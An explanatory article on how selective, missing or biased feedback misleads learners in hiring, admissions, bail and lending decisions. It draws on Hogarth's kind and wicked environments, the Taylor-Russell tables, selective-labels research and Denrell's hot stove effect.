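# How feedback misleads learners in wicked environments

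## What makes feedback trustworthy or misleading

In a wicked learning environment, people learn the wrong lessons from experience because the feedback on their judgments is missing or systematically unlike the situations where they will apply what they learned. In a kind learning environment, the feedback matches those situations. Psychologists who study judgment use these terms to explain why some people become experts through long practice while others only become confident. The problem can arise in any institution that makes choices and then looks at how they turned out, including employers, universities, lenders, and companies that train AI models on human ratings.

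The standard example of misleading feedback comes from the medical author Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. He thought the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before making his forecast. His predictions of typhoid always came true, according to Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain that he was giving his patients typhoid because he did not wash his hands.

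The story is an anecdote, and the physician's perfect record may be exaggerated, but the mechanism is plausible because typhoid does spread on unwashed hands. He received plenty of clear feedback, all of which appeared to confirm his diagnoses. To discover his mistake, he would have had to wash his hands or leave some of the patients he suspected untouched, and then see who fell ill, but nothing in his routine gave him a reason to try this.

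### Missing, noisy and systematically wrong feedback

People learn from an outcome only if they see it soon enough and clearly enough to connect it with their judgment. The outcome also has to depend on what they judged, not on what they did next. Feedback can fail to meet these conditions in three ways.

Sometimes learners get no feedback. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* quotes Robin Hogarth, the psychologist who introduced the terms kind and wicked, on the example of emergency-room physicians. Patients with minor complaints go home to their own doctors, serious cases move to another ward, and the emergency staff rarely find out how either group fared. Sometimes feedback is noisy, as when a poker player makes the right bet and loses the hand. Sometimes it is systematically wrong, as on the typhoid ward, with repeated errors in the same direction.

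More experience reduces random error in what a learner concludes, but not systematic error. Suppose a manager wants to know what share of hires with a certain test score do well, and the true figure is 60 percent. If supervisors report accurately, the manager's estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points after 25 hires and about 2.5 points after 400. Now suppose that supervisors dislike reporting failure, so 75 percent of hires get a good report. After 25 hires with that result, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 58 to 92 percent, which still includes the true figure. After 400 hires, it runs from about 71 to 79 percent, so the manager is more certain but has ruled out the true figure.

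The expected squared error of such an estimate is b² + σ²/n, where b is the systematic error, σ² is the variance of a single outcome and n is the number of outcomes seen. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. When feedback is missing, n stays at zero no matter how many patients pass through the ward. Confidence may still grow, because making a judgment many times feels like having a track record.

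### From good feedback to matching settings

Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments in a 2001 book, *Educating Intuition*. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) describes kind environments as those where people receive timely and accurate feedback, and wicked ones as those where feedback is lacking or misleading. Weather forecasting is the usual example of a kind environment, because forecasters can check a forecast against the next day's weather, which the forecast doesn't affect. A loan officer gets worse feedback, because it may take a long time to learn whether a borrower repays, and granting or refusing the loan can itself change how the borrower fares.

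How severely mistakes are penalized is separate from whether feedback is accurate. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) reported five experiments on a repeated decision task that varied how severely the task penalized departures from the best decision. People did best at intermediate severity, so a kind environment does not guarantee good learning.

The 2015 paper changed the definition of a wicked environment from one based on the quality of feedback to one based on a comparison between two sets of cases. In the learning setting, L, a person learns how things are related, such as test scores and job performance. In the target setting, T, the person uses that knowledge to predict or choose. Textbook statistics assumes that both are random samples from one population. Hogarth and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how well L and T match. Feedback can therefore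 be prompt and accurate about every case in L and still mislead about T. For example, a manager with complete, accurate records on every past hire has no direct evidence about the kind of person the firm has never hired.

The paper sorts the possible matches into six cases and illustrates them all with a manager who uses a test to select job candidates. Two of them are kind. In case A, the settings match exactly and the test predicts performance perfectly. In case B, they match except for random error, so higher scorers tend to do better, with exceptions in both directions.

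The other four are wicked. In Case C, data are missing because L covers only part of T. The firm has hired only people who scored above 10, so the manager has never seen how low scorers perform. Survivorship bias is another example, since failed businesses disappear and people judge the odds of success from those that remain.

Case D reverses the relation, so that T is only a part of L. In the paper's example, the local university has lowered its admission standards and the best-qualified graduates no longer apply, but the manager has not noticed. A given score may still predict the same outcome as before, but the manager now expects too much of the group. The test will also separate candidates less well within their narrower range.

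In case E, the settings overlap only in part, for systematic reasons. The firm gives the people it selects special treatment, such as excellent mentors, so they perform better than the test alone would predict, and the manager credits the test. Case E also includes self-fulfilling prophecies and situations that combine the faults of C and D. In case F, the extreme, L and T have nothing in common, as when the manager judges candidates by physical appearance, which has no bearing on how they perform.

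The scheme is a way of classifying tasks, not an experimental result, and its scatter plots are invented illustrations. It helps identify whether an error comes from the person or the environment. If someone errs in a kind environment, the fault lies with the person, who may have combined good information badly, whereas in a wicked environment a careful reasoner can go wrong by trusting the data. Some evidence suggests that correcting the environment also corrects people's judgment. In earlier work by two of the same researchers, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong.

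Change over time makes an environment wicked only if the learner cannot see the pattern. Seasons change, but anyone who has lived through a few years can learn the cycle. The learner also doesn't have to cause the mismatch. The typhoid physician caused the mismatch in his case, but a forecaster asked to predict beyond the range of all past data just lacks relevant experience.

### Degrees of wickedness

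Environments can be more or less wicked, and outcomes in a kind environment can still be hard to predict. Suppose a test in case B, a kind environment, correlates at only 0.1 with performance. It accounts for 1 percent of the variation among candidates, so a manager who relies on it will constantly be wrong, though in no particular direction. Now suppose a test in case C, a wicked environment, correlates at 0.6 in a firm that has hired only high scorers. If performance rises with test scores in a straight line, the trend among the people hired also holds for the people turned away, and this manager predicts far better than the one in case B. If the line bends below the cutoff, the firm's records will not show it. Hogarth and colleagues accept that prediction can be worse in a very noisy case B than in case C. They distinguish the cases by whether the mismatch is random or systematic, which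 determines whether more data can be expected to help.

People usually don't correct for a mismatch because they don't look for one. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, observe that people are typically unaware and uncritical of the conditions in which they learned. Assuming that the future will resemble the sample is also easy, and often good enough when a decision needs only a rough direction. Even when a manager knows that low scorers are missing from the records, it is unclear how to adjust for unseen cases.

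### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they sense an infection before blood tests show it. Kahneman and Klein thought that long-range political forecasters fail the first because the events are too complex for anyone to foresee. An expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt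 that he understood each candidate even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

These conditions require more than an environment that is kind in the two-settings sense. Stock prices are public, so an investor can follow the shares they passed over as easily as the ones they bought. This makes the feedback unusually complete. Yet Kahneman and Klein hold that public information is almost useless for predicting a single share's future value, because the price already reflects that information. An investor may learn little from this feedback, but the reason is closer to extreme noise than to a filtered or distorted record.

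### Tasks, not professions

Commoncog, a business publication, objects to calling whole fields "wicked" because Hogarth was describing the structure in which a person learns, which can differ from one part of a field to another and which people can often improve. Medicine, for example, has plenty of valid cues to disease, but an emergency physician's patients leave before the outcome is known. A hospital could ease this problem by sending the results back to the physician. Still, writers often apply the word to whole occupations or fields, as the education writer David Didau does when he presents Hogarth's distinction as one between kind and wicked "domains".

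Research on expertise supports the objection. Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, such as livestock judges and test pilots. It also listed occupations in which they perform poorly, such as college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be skilled at assessing accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise and think it is the rule.

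Admissions work divides in the same way. An officer learns within weeks whether each guess about who will accept an offer was right, but guesses about who would flourish at the university can be checked only for applicants who enroll, and only years later. Calling admissions wicked obscures this difference. The objection has a limit, however, because better records can supply missing feedback but not cues that do not exist. Hogarth's checklist in *Educating Intuition* fits the narrower usage. It covers how often a person has made this kind of judgment, whether the feedback was clear and immediate, whether the person's own actions could have biased it, and what part luck played.

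### The vocabulary of selection

Three terms help describe the results of hiring and admissions decisions. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 100 candidates, and 50 of the 100 would succeed if hired. The *base rate*, the share of all candidates who would succeed if accepted, is 50 percent. The *selection ratio*, the share of all candidates who are accepted, is 20 percent. If 14 of the 20 people hired succeed, the *hit rate*, the share of accepted candidates who succeed, is 70 percent.

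*Validity* is how strongly a judgment or test score correlates with the outcome it is meant to predict, across all candidates and not only the accepted ones. (Kahneman and Klein use the word differently, for the regularity of an environment.) At zero validity, the employer would do no better than choosing at random, and about 10 of the 20 hires would succeed. Taylor and Russell showed in 1939 how the base rate, selection ratio and validity together determine the hit rate. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the modern formula for the hit rate, defined as the probability that a selected candidate succeeds. The formula assumes that scores and performance jointly follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, 14 successes in 20 correspond to a validity of about 0.35.

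An employer sees the hit rate directly, but not the validity. If the base rate had been 80 percent, hiring at random would have produced about 16 good hires out of 20, more than the skilled employer's 14. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, warned that people can receive positive feedback in spite of their judgment rather than because of it.

A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen differently. For a rejected candidate, it is how they would have done in the job. In the example, 50 candidates would have succeeded and the employer hired 14 of them, so 36 of the 80 people turned away would have done well, but the employer's records contain no evidence of their ability.

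## Rejected candidates whose outcomes are never seen

An employer never sees how the candidates it rejected would have performed, so it has nothing to compare its successful hires with and cannot tell whether its way of choosing works.

### Four cells, two of them empty

An employer either accepts or rejects each candidate, and each candidate either would succeed in the job or would fail. Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom would succeed, and hires 200 of them on the strength of a worthless interview, one whose ratings have no relation to job performance. The people it hires are then like a random draw from the applicants, and on average the results look like this:

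| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Rejected | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The firm sees outcomes only for the top row. It knows that it rejected 800 people, but not how they divide between the two lower cells. Its 100 good employees all impressed an interviewer, and it never learns that 400 of the people it rejected would have done just as well. It does see its 100 failures, but it can easily attribute those to a demanding job or the general difficulty of judging people.

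The firm has only 200 places, so even a perfect interview would have turned away 300 people who would have succeeded. The worthless interview turned away 400, and 100 of those rejections were mistakes because the places went to people who failed.

The top row provides very little information about the interview. Let u be the number of rejected applicants who would have succeeded. The base rate is (100 + u)/1,000. Since u could be anywhere from 0 to 800, the firm's records are consistent with any base rate from 10 to 90 percent. The interviewers choose better than chance if u is below 400 and worse if it is above 400. Another ten years of records with the same hit rate would not narrow the range.

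An example from University of Oklahoma teaching slides plots the SAT scores of 250 students against their grade averages, so outcomes are known both above and below the cutoff score. Of the 108 students above the cutoff, 85 succeed, a hit rate of 79 percent. Of the 142 below it, 43 also succeed. A university that had admitted only the 108 would know the hit rate but could not work out the base rate of 51 percent, which is the success rate expected from admitting students at random.

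### What moves the hit rate

The Taylor-Russell formula shows how far a hit rate can mislead. It takes the share of all candidates who both clear the cutoff and would succeed, and divides it by the share who clear the cutoff. On the same normal-distribution assumption as before, an employer who accepts a fifth of its candidates gets these hit rates:

| Base rate | Validity 0 | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.5 |
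|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 33 percent | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 67 percent | 78 percent |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 90 percent | 96 percent |

An employer with a worthless interview but strong applicants might see 80 percent of its hires succeed, while one with a good test but average applicants sees 78 percent. If the two compared results, the first might well advise the second to copy its interview.

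The hit rate also depends on the selection ratio. At a base rate of 50 percent and a validity of 0.5, it is 57 percent for an employer who accepts four candidates in five, 67 percent for one who accepts half, and 88 percent for one who accepts one in twenty. A firm that attracts more applicants for the same number of jobs can therefore get better hires from the same test.

If the test is worthless, though, being choosier doesn't raise the hit rate. An employer can therefore get a clue to the test's validity, without data on rejected candidates, by checking whether its hit rate rises in years when it accepts a smaller share of applicants. This works only if the applicants are otherwise similar from year to year, and a firm that suddenly draws more applicants is probably drawing different ones. Correlating interview ratings with performance among the people hired doesn't make up for the missing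 data either, because those people cover only a narrow range of ratings.

### The Houston medical school

Occasionally an outside event reveals how some rejected candidates perform. In 1979, when that year's admissions were nearly over, a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, as *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) recounts. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they choose. In a 1987 paper, DeVaul and colleagues compared them with the students the school had initially accepted and found no meaningful differences in attrition, academic performance, clinical performance or honors at the end of medical school and one postgraduate year.

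Dana and colleagues do not report where the 50 had stood in the school's ranking, so it is unclear how badly the result reflects on the interviews. Suppose the interviews had a modest validity of 0.35, half of all applicants would do well, and the school accepted a fifth of them. About 70 percent of the accepted students would then do well, compared with about 60 percent of applicants in the tenth just below the cutoff and only about 26 percent in the bottom tenth. A comparison involving only 50 students could easily miss the first gap, but the second would be hard to overlook. The result is therefore strong evidence that the interviews were close to worthless if the 50 came from near the bottom, but if they came from just below the cutoff, it shows little more than that the school could not separate applicants it had ranked almost equally.

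The result has other limits. Fifty students are too few to measure an uncommon outcome like dropping out precisely. If 5 of them had left, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 4 to 21 percent. If nearly everyone admitted to medical school completes it, we can't learn much from attrition about who was the better choice. The school also taught both groups for years, which may have narrowed an initial difference between them. Even so, this is a rare case in which an institution was forced to see how people it had rejected turned out.

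### Interviews that feel informative

Before the legislature stepped in, the Houston interviewers had little reason to doubt themselves, partly because an interview itself seems to show that interviewing works. Dana and colleagues tested this in experiments where they knew the outcome for every person judged.

In Study 1, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, they learned the student's earlier grade average, and the experimenters told them that this figure alone was the best statistical predictor. Sixty-eight of them also predicted a second student's grades from background information alone.

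The experimenters randomly assigned each interviewer to one of three kinds of interview. Some could ask anything. Others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and the interviewee answered truthfully. The third kind began the same way, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly chose each answer by a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words, which made the answers effectively random.

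None of the interviewers noticed when answers were random. Their predictions correlated at 0.31 with students' later grades when they had interviewed the student, and at 0.61 when they had not. The students' earlier grade average alone correlated at 0.65. The interviewers had this average, the best predictor, but relied on it less after the conversation, an effect the researchers call dilution. Predictions correlated at 0.42 after partly random interviews, 0.20 after truthful two-answer interviews and 0.29 after free ones, though these differences may be due to chance. Asked on a four-point scale whether the interview had given them valuable information, interviewers who got random answers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.00 and 3.12 in the other two groups.

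The finding about confidence is better supported than the finding that interviews do harm. The Study 1 correlations are based on only seven semester grade averages, from five interviewees. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight other people, and their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (a correlation of 0.28) and without one (0.26). Earlier grades also predicted less well for this group than in Study 1 (0.37). But random answers again seemed as informative to the students as truthful ones. When the researchers revealed that half of the recordings were random, 19 of the 32 students who had watched a random one still guessed that theirs was genuine. In a third study, 57 percent of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none.

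### Feedback only after a yes

The interviewers at Carnegie Mellon never learned how their predictions turned out, whereas an employer learns about the people it hires but not the ones it rejects. Psychologists call this conditional feedback. They study it by giving participants a long series of accept-or-reject decisions and showing the outcome only after an acceptance. They mainly measure the decision threshold, which is how promising a case has to look before someone accepts it.

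The hiring threshold might creep upwards under conditional feedback because employers see only one of their two kinds of mistake. When someone they hired fails, the obvious response is to be stricter next time. They never find out that someone they rejected would have succeeded, so that mistake never prompts them to relax. With full feedback, the two kinds of mistake would push the threshold in opposite directions, and it could settle between them.

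Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, built a mathematical model of how people learn a threshold, drawing on signal detection theory, the study of how to set a cutoff when the evidence is noisy. Adapted to conditional feedback, the model reproduced some earlier experimental findings, and Ghaffarzadegan concluded that this kind of feedback can hinder learning. In a 2025 article, the Minneapolis Fed raised a related worry about lenders and judges. Nobody can observe that a refused loan would have been repaid, and this one-sided feedback may make decision-makers harsher than they should be.

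Experiments only partly support the prediction. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) compared full with conditional feedback when 20, 50 or 80 percent of the cases were positive. At the two higher base rates, people with conditional feedback accepted systematically fewer cases than people with full feedback. At 20 percent, they eventually accepted about as many, but took longer to get there. People performed best with full feedback, but the advantage was small after 300 practice decisions. Few hiring managers, however, make 300 decisions and learn promptly how each hire turned out.

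The same three researchers later changed the task to passenger screening, where a screener finds out whether someone is carrying anything only by searching them. *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower, 2018) reports that people again searched fewer passengers with conditional feedback than with full feedback when base rates were moderate or high. When only 10 percent of passengers were worth searching, people searched more with conditional feedback. The researchers describe this as a more exploratory strategy and doubt that any single explanation covers all their results. Perhaps some people notice that a screener who seldom searches learns almost nothing when targets are rare. For hiring, the results suggest that employers are most likely to become too strict when good applicants are plentiful, which is also when strictness turns away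 the most good people.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues proposed in *Constructivist Coding* (2007) that when people don't see an outcome, they assume it was what they expected rather than treating it as unknown. A recruiter who rejects someone as unsuitable would then remember the case as one more unsuitable applicant. In their experiment, what people learned from a simple decision task was partly a reconstruction from their general knowledge of the task, not just a record of the outcomes they had seen.

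In the 1,000-applicant example, a manager who fills in the gaps by assuming that all 800 rejected applicants were unsuitable will believe that the base rate is 10 percent, when it is 50. The manager will also count 900 correct decisions, 100 good hires and 800 rejections. The true number is 500, which is what tossing a coin for each applicant would get on average.

*Living and Learning* (2012) reports two experiments with a recruitment task. When participants hired fewer applicants, they came to believe that fewer applicants were suitable. Participants told to perform as well as possible hired few applicants and kept their incorrect initial beliefs, because the small sample they selected seemed to confirm them. Participants told to focus on learning hired more people, saw a more representative sample and revised their beliefs. Participants could learn from outcomes, but they did not correct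 for the outcomes that their own choices had hidden.

Assuming that rejected candidates would have failed isn't always harmful. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues found that, contrary to a common worry, learning from selective feedback did not impair people's performance. A likely reason is that the assumption is often nearly right. If only 5 percent of applicants would succeed, a recruiter who assumes that everyone rejected would have failed will be wrong about very few of them. The assumption does the most damage when many applicants are suitable and the selection method is poor. Stewart and colleagues found partial support for constructivist coding in their data, and their simulations pointed to overconfidence in the decisions that brought no feedback.

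### Selective labels in bail decisions

Bail decisions fall into the same four cells. A judge either releases a defendant until trial or keeps them in jail, and only released defendants have the chance to miss a court date or commit another crime. In machine learning, a label is the known answer from which a model learns. Computer scientists call the resulting court records selective labels because the judge's decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

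A model trained on these records estimates a different probability from the one the court needs. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the difference in symbols. Let X stand for what is on file about a defendant, let Y = 1 if the defendant would miss the court date, and let D = 1 if the judge grants release. The court needs P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a defendant with this file would fail to appear, but the records give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability among defendants whom a judge chose to release. The two can differ whenever judges act on something that isn't in the file. For example, if judges release young men who come to court with their families and jail those who come alone, and the file doesn't record who came with them, the model may underestimate the risk for young men with similar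 files as a whole.

Judges also get less help from experience than people in many experiments do. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending about as accurately as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. In that design, participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, people fell much further behind the algorithm.

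### What lenient judges reveal

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released, the 10 extra releases account for the 4 extra failures. So about 40 percent of the defendants jailed only because they drew the strict judge would have missed their court date, which the strict judge's own records could not have shown.

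Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same variation to compare an algorithm with judges, in a method they call contraction. The method starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. The algorithm then hypothetically jails the 10 it rates riskiest. If those 10 include 6 of the 18 who failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the 80 still free. The strict judge also released 80 people and had 14 failures, so the algorithm did better at the same release rate. The comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, and it remains valid even when judges rely on impressions missing from the file, which would make most other methods fail.

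Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this kind of reasoning to a large set of bail decisions. In one simulation, using the algorithm's predictions to choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. A judge may also care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

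The method is limited because nobody sees outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails. In the example, these are the last 10 of the 100 defendants. The overall rate of failure to appear would be 18 percent if all 10 came to court and 28 percent if none did. This range is much narrower than the 10 to 90 percent range for the firm with the worthless interview, but only because the lenient judge released nearly everyone. A firm whose most generous manager hires one applicant in four would learn far less from the comparison. The 40 percent estimate also assumes that judges rank defendants in roughly the same order and differ only in leniency. If the strict judge worries about drug charges and the lenient one about missed court dates, subtracting one judge's failures from the other's no longer isolates a particular group.

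Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to correct discriminatory algorithms. The algorithms' inputs differed systematically between white and Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Measuring and removing those differences requires an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and the variation between judges helps to provide one. The corrected algorithms eliminated this form of discrimination and also predicted more accurately.

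### Cases that everyone rejects

Standard corrections for a skewed sample give extra weight to the kinds of people who seldom appear in it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this fails when some kinds of people never appear. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no released cases to reweight. A model can still make a prediction for such a defendant, but only by extrapolating from other people.

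They propose using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. If the estimated chance that anyone would accept a case is below 5 percent, they add it to the training data as though the experts' prediction had come true. They tested this on 83,311 referrals made between 2010 and 2014 to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether authorities removed the child from home within two years. The method made little difference on the real data, which contained few cases that staff would almost certainly have screened out. They then altered the data so that staff confidently and correctly screened out many more. On the altered data, a model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on the screened-out cases, and testing it only on observed outcomes did not reveal this.

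The proposal deliberately records a rejected case as a correct rejection, as participants in the recruitment experiments did without noticing. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the experts agree. Judges who all refuse to release murder suspects may well be right about the risk. But an admissions committee whose members share a mistaken idea of what a good doctor sounds like would agree just as strongly, and the method would copy their mistake into the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it for later work.

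The commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new techniques by Ben-Michael and colleagues for judging an AI system from records of human decisions. The techniques improve on the rules of thumb that analysts use, and Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated them in a real criminal justice setting. But better statistics can only make fuller use of the variation that already exists in past decisions.

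### Accepting people in order to learn

An institution can also create the missing data by accepting some people it would otherwise reject. The firm with 1,000 applicants could give 20 of its 200 places to people chosen at random from those it rejected. If the interview did not predict success, about 10 of them would succeed. Even with such a small sample, that result would be enough to rule out the idea that nearly everyone rejected was unsuitable.

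The better the interview is, the more good employees the firm gives up by running the trial. If the interview is worthless, the firm loses nothing, because the 20 rejected candidates do as well as anyone else it might have hired. If the interview has a validity of 0.5, about 78 percent of ordinary hires succeed and about 43 percent of the rejected candidates would, so the firm gives up roughly 7 good employees. The firms that most need the trial therefore lose the least by running it, although a firm confident in its interview will expect to lose many good employees.

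Picking at random is a crude way to explore. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a more selective way, using applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They built two algorithms to decide who should get a first interview. One used ordinary supervised learning to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and chose those with the highest chance. The other added a bonus for uncertainty by ranking applicants by the top of the plausible range for that chance. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 30 percent, with a plausible range of 27 to 33, and another has an estimated chance of 28 percent, with a range of 15 to 41. The first algorithm would choose the applicant at 30 percent, while the second would choose the other, because 41 is higher than 33. Once the firm has interviewed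 several people like that applicant, the range narrows and the bonus shrinks. If few of them are hired, the algorithm stops choosing similar applicants.

Li and colleagues also faced a selective labels problem, since the firm's records showed hiring outcomes only for applicants it had interviewed. Among those applicants, the ones the algorithms scored highly were much more likely to be hired, while the human screeners' preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. Li and colleagues then estimated outcomes for the other applicants from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. On this estimate, the firm would hire 32 percent of the people the ordinary algorithm chose and 27 percent of those the exploring one chose, compared with 10 percent of those its human screeners chose.

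That estimate would be wrong if screeners had noticed promising signs that were missing from the data. The third approach tested for this in the same way as the bail studies, which was possible because the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random and some screeners were stricter than others. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not noticing such signs.

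The two algorithms differed most in whom they chose. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 percent of the people the firm actually interviewed. The ordinary algorithm would have cut their share to 4.2 percent, and the exploring algorithm would have raised it to 24.3 percent. Ordinary supervised learning favors groups with a proven record at the firm, which a group the firm has rarely interviewed has had little chance to build. The exploring algorithm was more likely to select applicants from such a group because the firm had little data on them. At the estimated rates, it produced about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary algorithm, but still well over twice as many as the human screeners.

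The exploration was only simulated. Neither algorithm chose real interviewees, and each could learn only from those of its picks whom the firm had interviewed. "Success" also meant being hired, so an applicant who would have been excellent in the job but whom the firm turned down after the interview went into the training data as a failure. Li and colleagues could compare scores with later performance ratings and promotions for only a small number of employees. For this group, the algorithms' scores tracked those outcomes better than a model of the human screeners' choices did.

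## Why bad first impressions go uncorrected

A firm that recruits from the same universities every year can get better feedback on them than on the candidates it rejects, because it can hire graduates from each university and see how they perform. But a bad start can cut this feedback off. Suppose a manager hires one graduate from a university, the hire fails, and the manager stops recruiting there. The manager's low opinion of the university will last even if the failure was bad luck. If the first graduate had done well by luck, the manager would have hired more people from there, and their results would have corrected the manager's overly high opinion.

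Underestimates tend to persist because learners avoid options that first went badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March showed that a learner can end up avoiding risk and change just by repeating whatever has worked. The learner doesn't need a cautious character, which is the usual explanation for why people and organizations often seem to dislike both. A risky option is more likely than a steady one to start with a misleadingly bad result, and a new method often goes badly until people have practiced it.

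### The two-period case

Suppose a learner tries an option whose outcomes follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first outcome is positive, the learner tries the option again and averages the two outcomes. If it is negative, the learner stops and keeps that outcome as the estimate.

Half of all learners get a positive first outcome, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. Their second outcome averages 0, so their final estimate averages 0.40. The other half start at −0.80 on average and stay there.

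| First outcome | Share of learners | Average first outcome | Average final estimate | Share × final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Negative | 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.40 |

The average final estimate is therefore 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, although the true value is 0 and every observation was an unbiased draw. In symbols, it is ½ × ½√(2/π) − ½√(2/π) = −¼√(2/π). Five in eight learners end up with a negative estimate. They are the half whose first outcome was negative, plus a quarter of the others, whose second outcome was bad enough to outweigh the first.

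If 1,000 of these learners pooled all the outcomes they had seen, about 1,500 in total, the average would be close to 0. The bias arises because each learner judges only from their own outcomes. Learners who have bad luck on the first try stop there, so that one outcome is their whole estimate, whereas those who have good luck try again and average the two outcomes.

More time doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the option is worth 0.5 on average and the alternative is a sure 0, so learners should stick with the option. If they drop it for good as soon as their running average falls to 0 or below, 31 percent will drop it after one outcome and about 47 percent will drop it eventually.

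### Trying an option less often

Few people avoid an option completely after a bad start. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of university A but still hires some from university B when too few from A accept its offers. The underestimate of the less favored option shrinks in such cases but doesn't disappear.

In Denrell's main illustration, a learner sees two outcomes, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The true value is again 0. Ten new outcomes dilute a first average of +1 to 2/12, or about 0.17, while one new outcome dilutes a first average of −1 only to −2/3. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59 percent of estimates are negative.

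The general result holds for any distribution of outcomes. Let μ be the option's true average, x̄₁ the average of the first k outcomes, and n the number of outcomes the learner sees afterwards. The first impression then has a weight of w = k/(k + n) in the final average, and the expected final average is

μ + Cov(x̄₁, w).

If a better start leads to more trials, w is smaller when x̄₁ is higher, so the covariance is negative and the learner underestimates the option on average. By contrast, a supervisor who watches new employees more closely when they start badly will tend to overestimate new employees as a group, because a worse start leads to more observations.

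The bias grows with the spread of outcomes. When Denrell raised the standard deviation in the illustration from 1 to 5, the average error went from −0.14 to −0.71. The bias fades as outcomes accumulate, but only if the learner keeps trying the option at least occasionally.

### Learners who reason perfectly

These learners take simple averages, without allowing for how little evidence a single outcome provides. A Bayesian learner, who starts with correct beliefs about what options are generally like and updates them by the rules of probability, would give one bad outcome less weight. Denrell proved that Bayesian learners' estimates are correct on average, but that most of these learners still end up with estimates that are too low.

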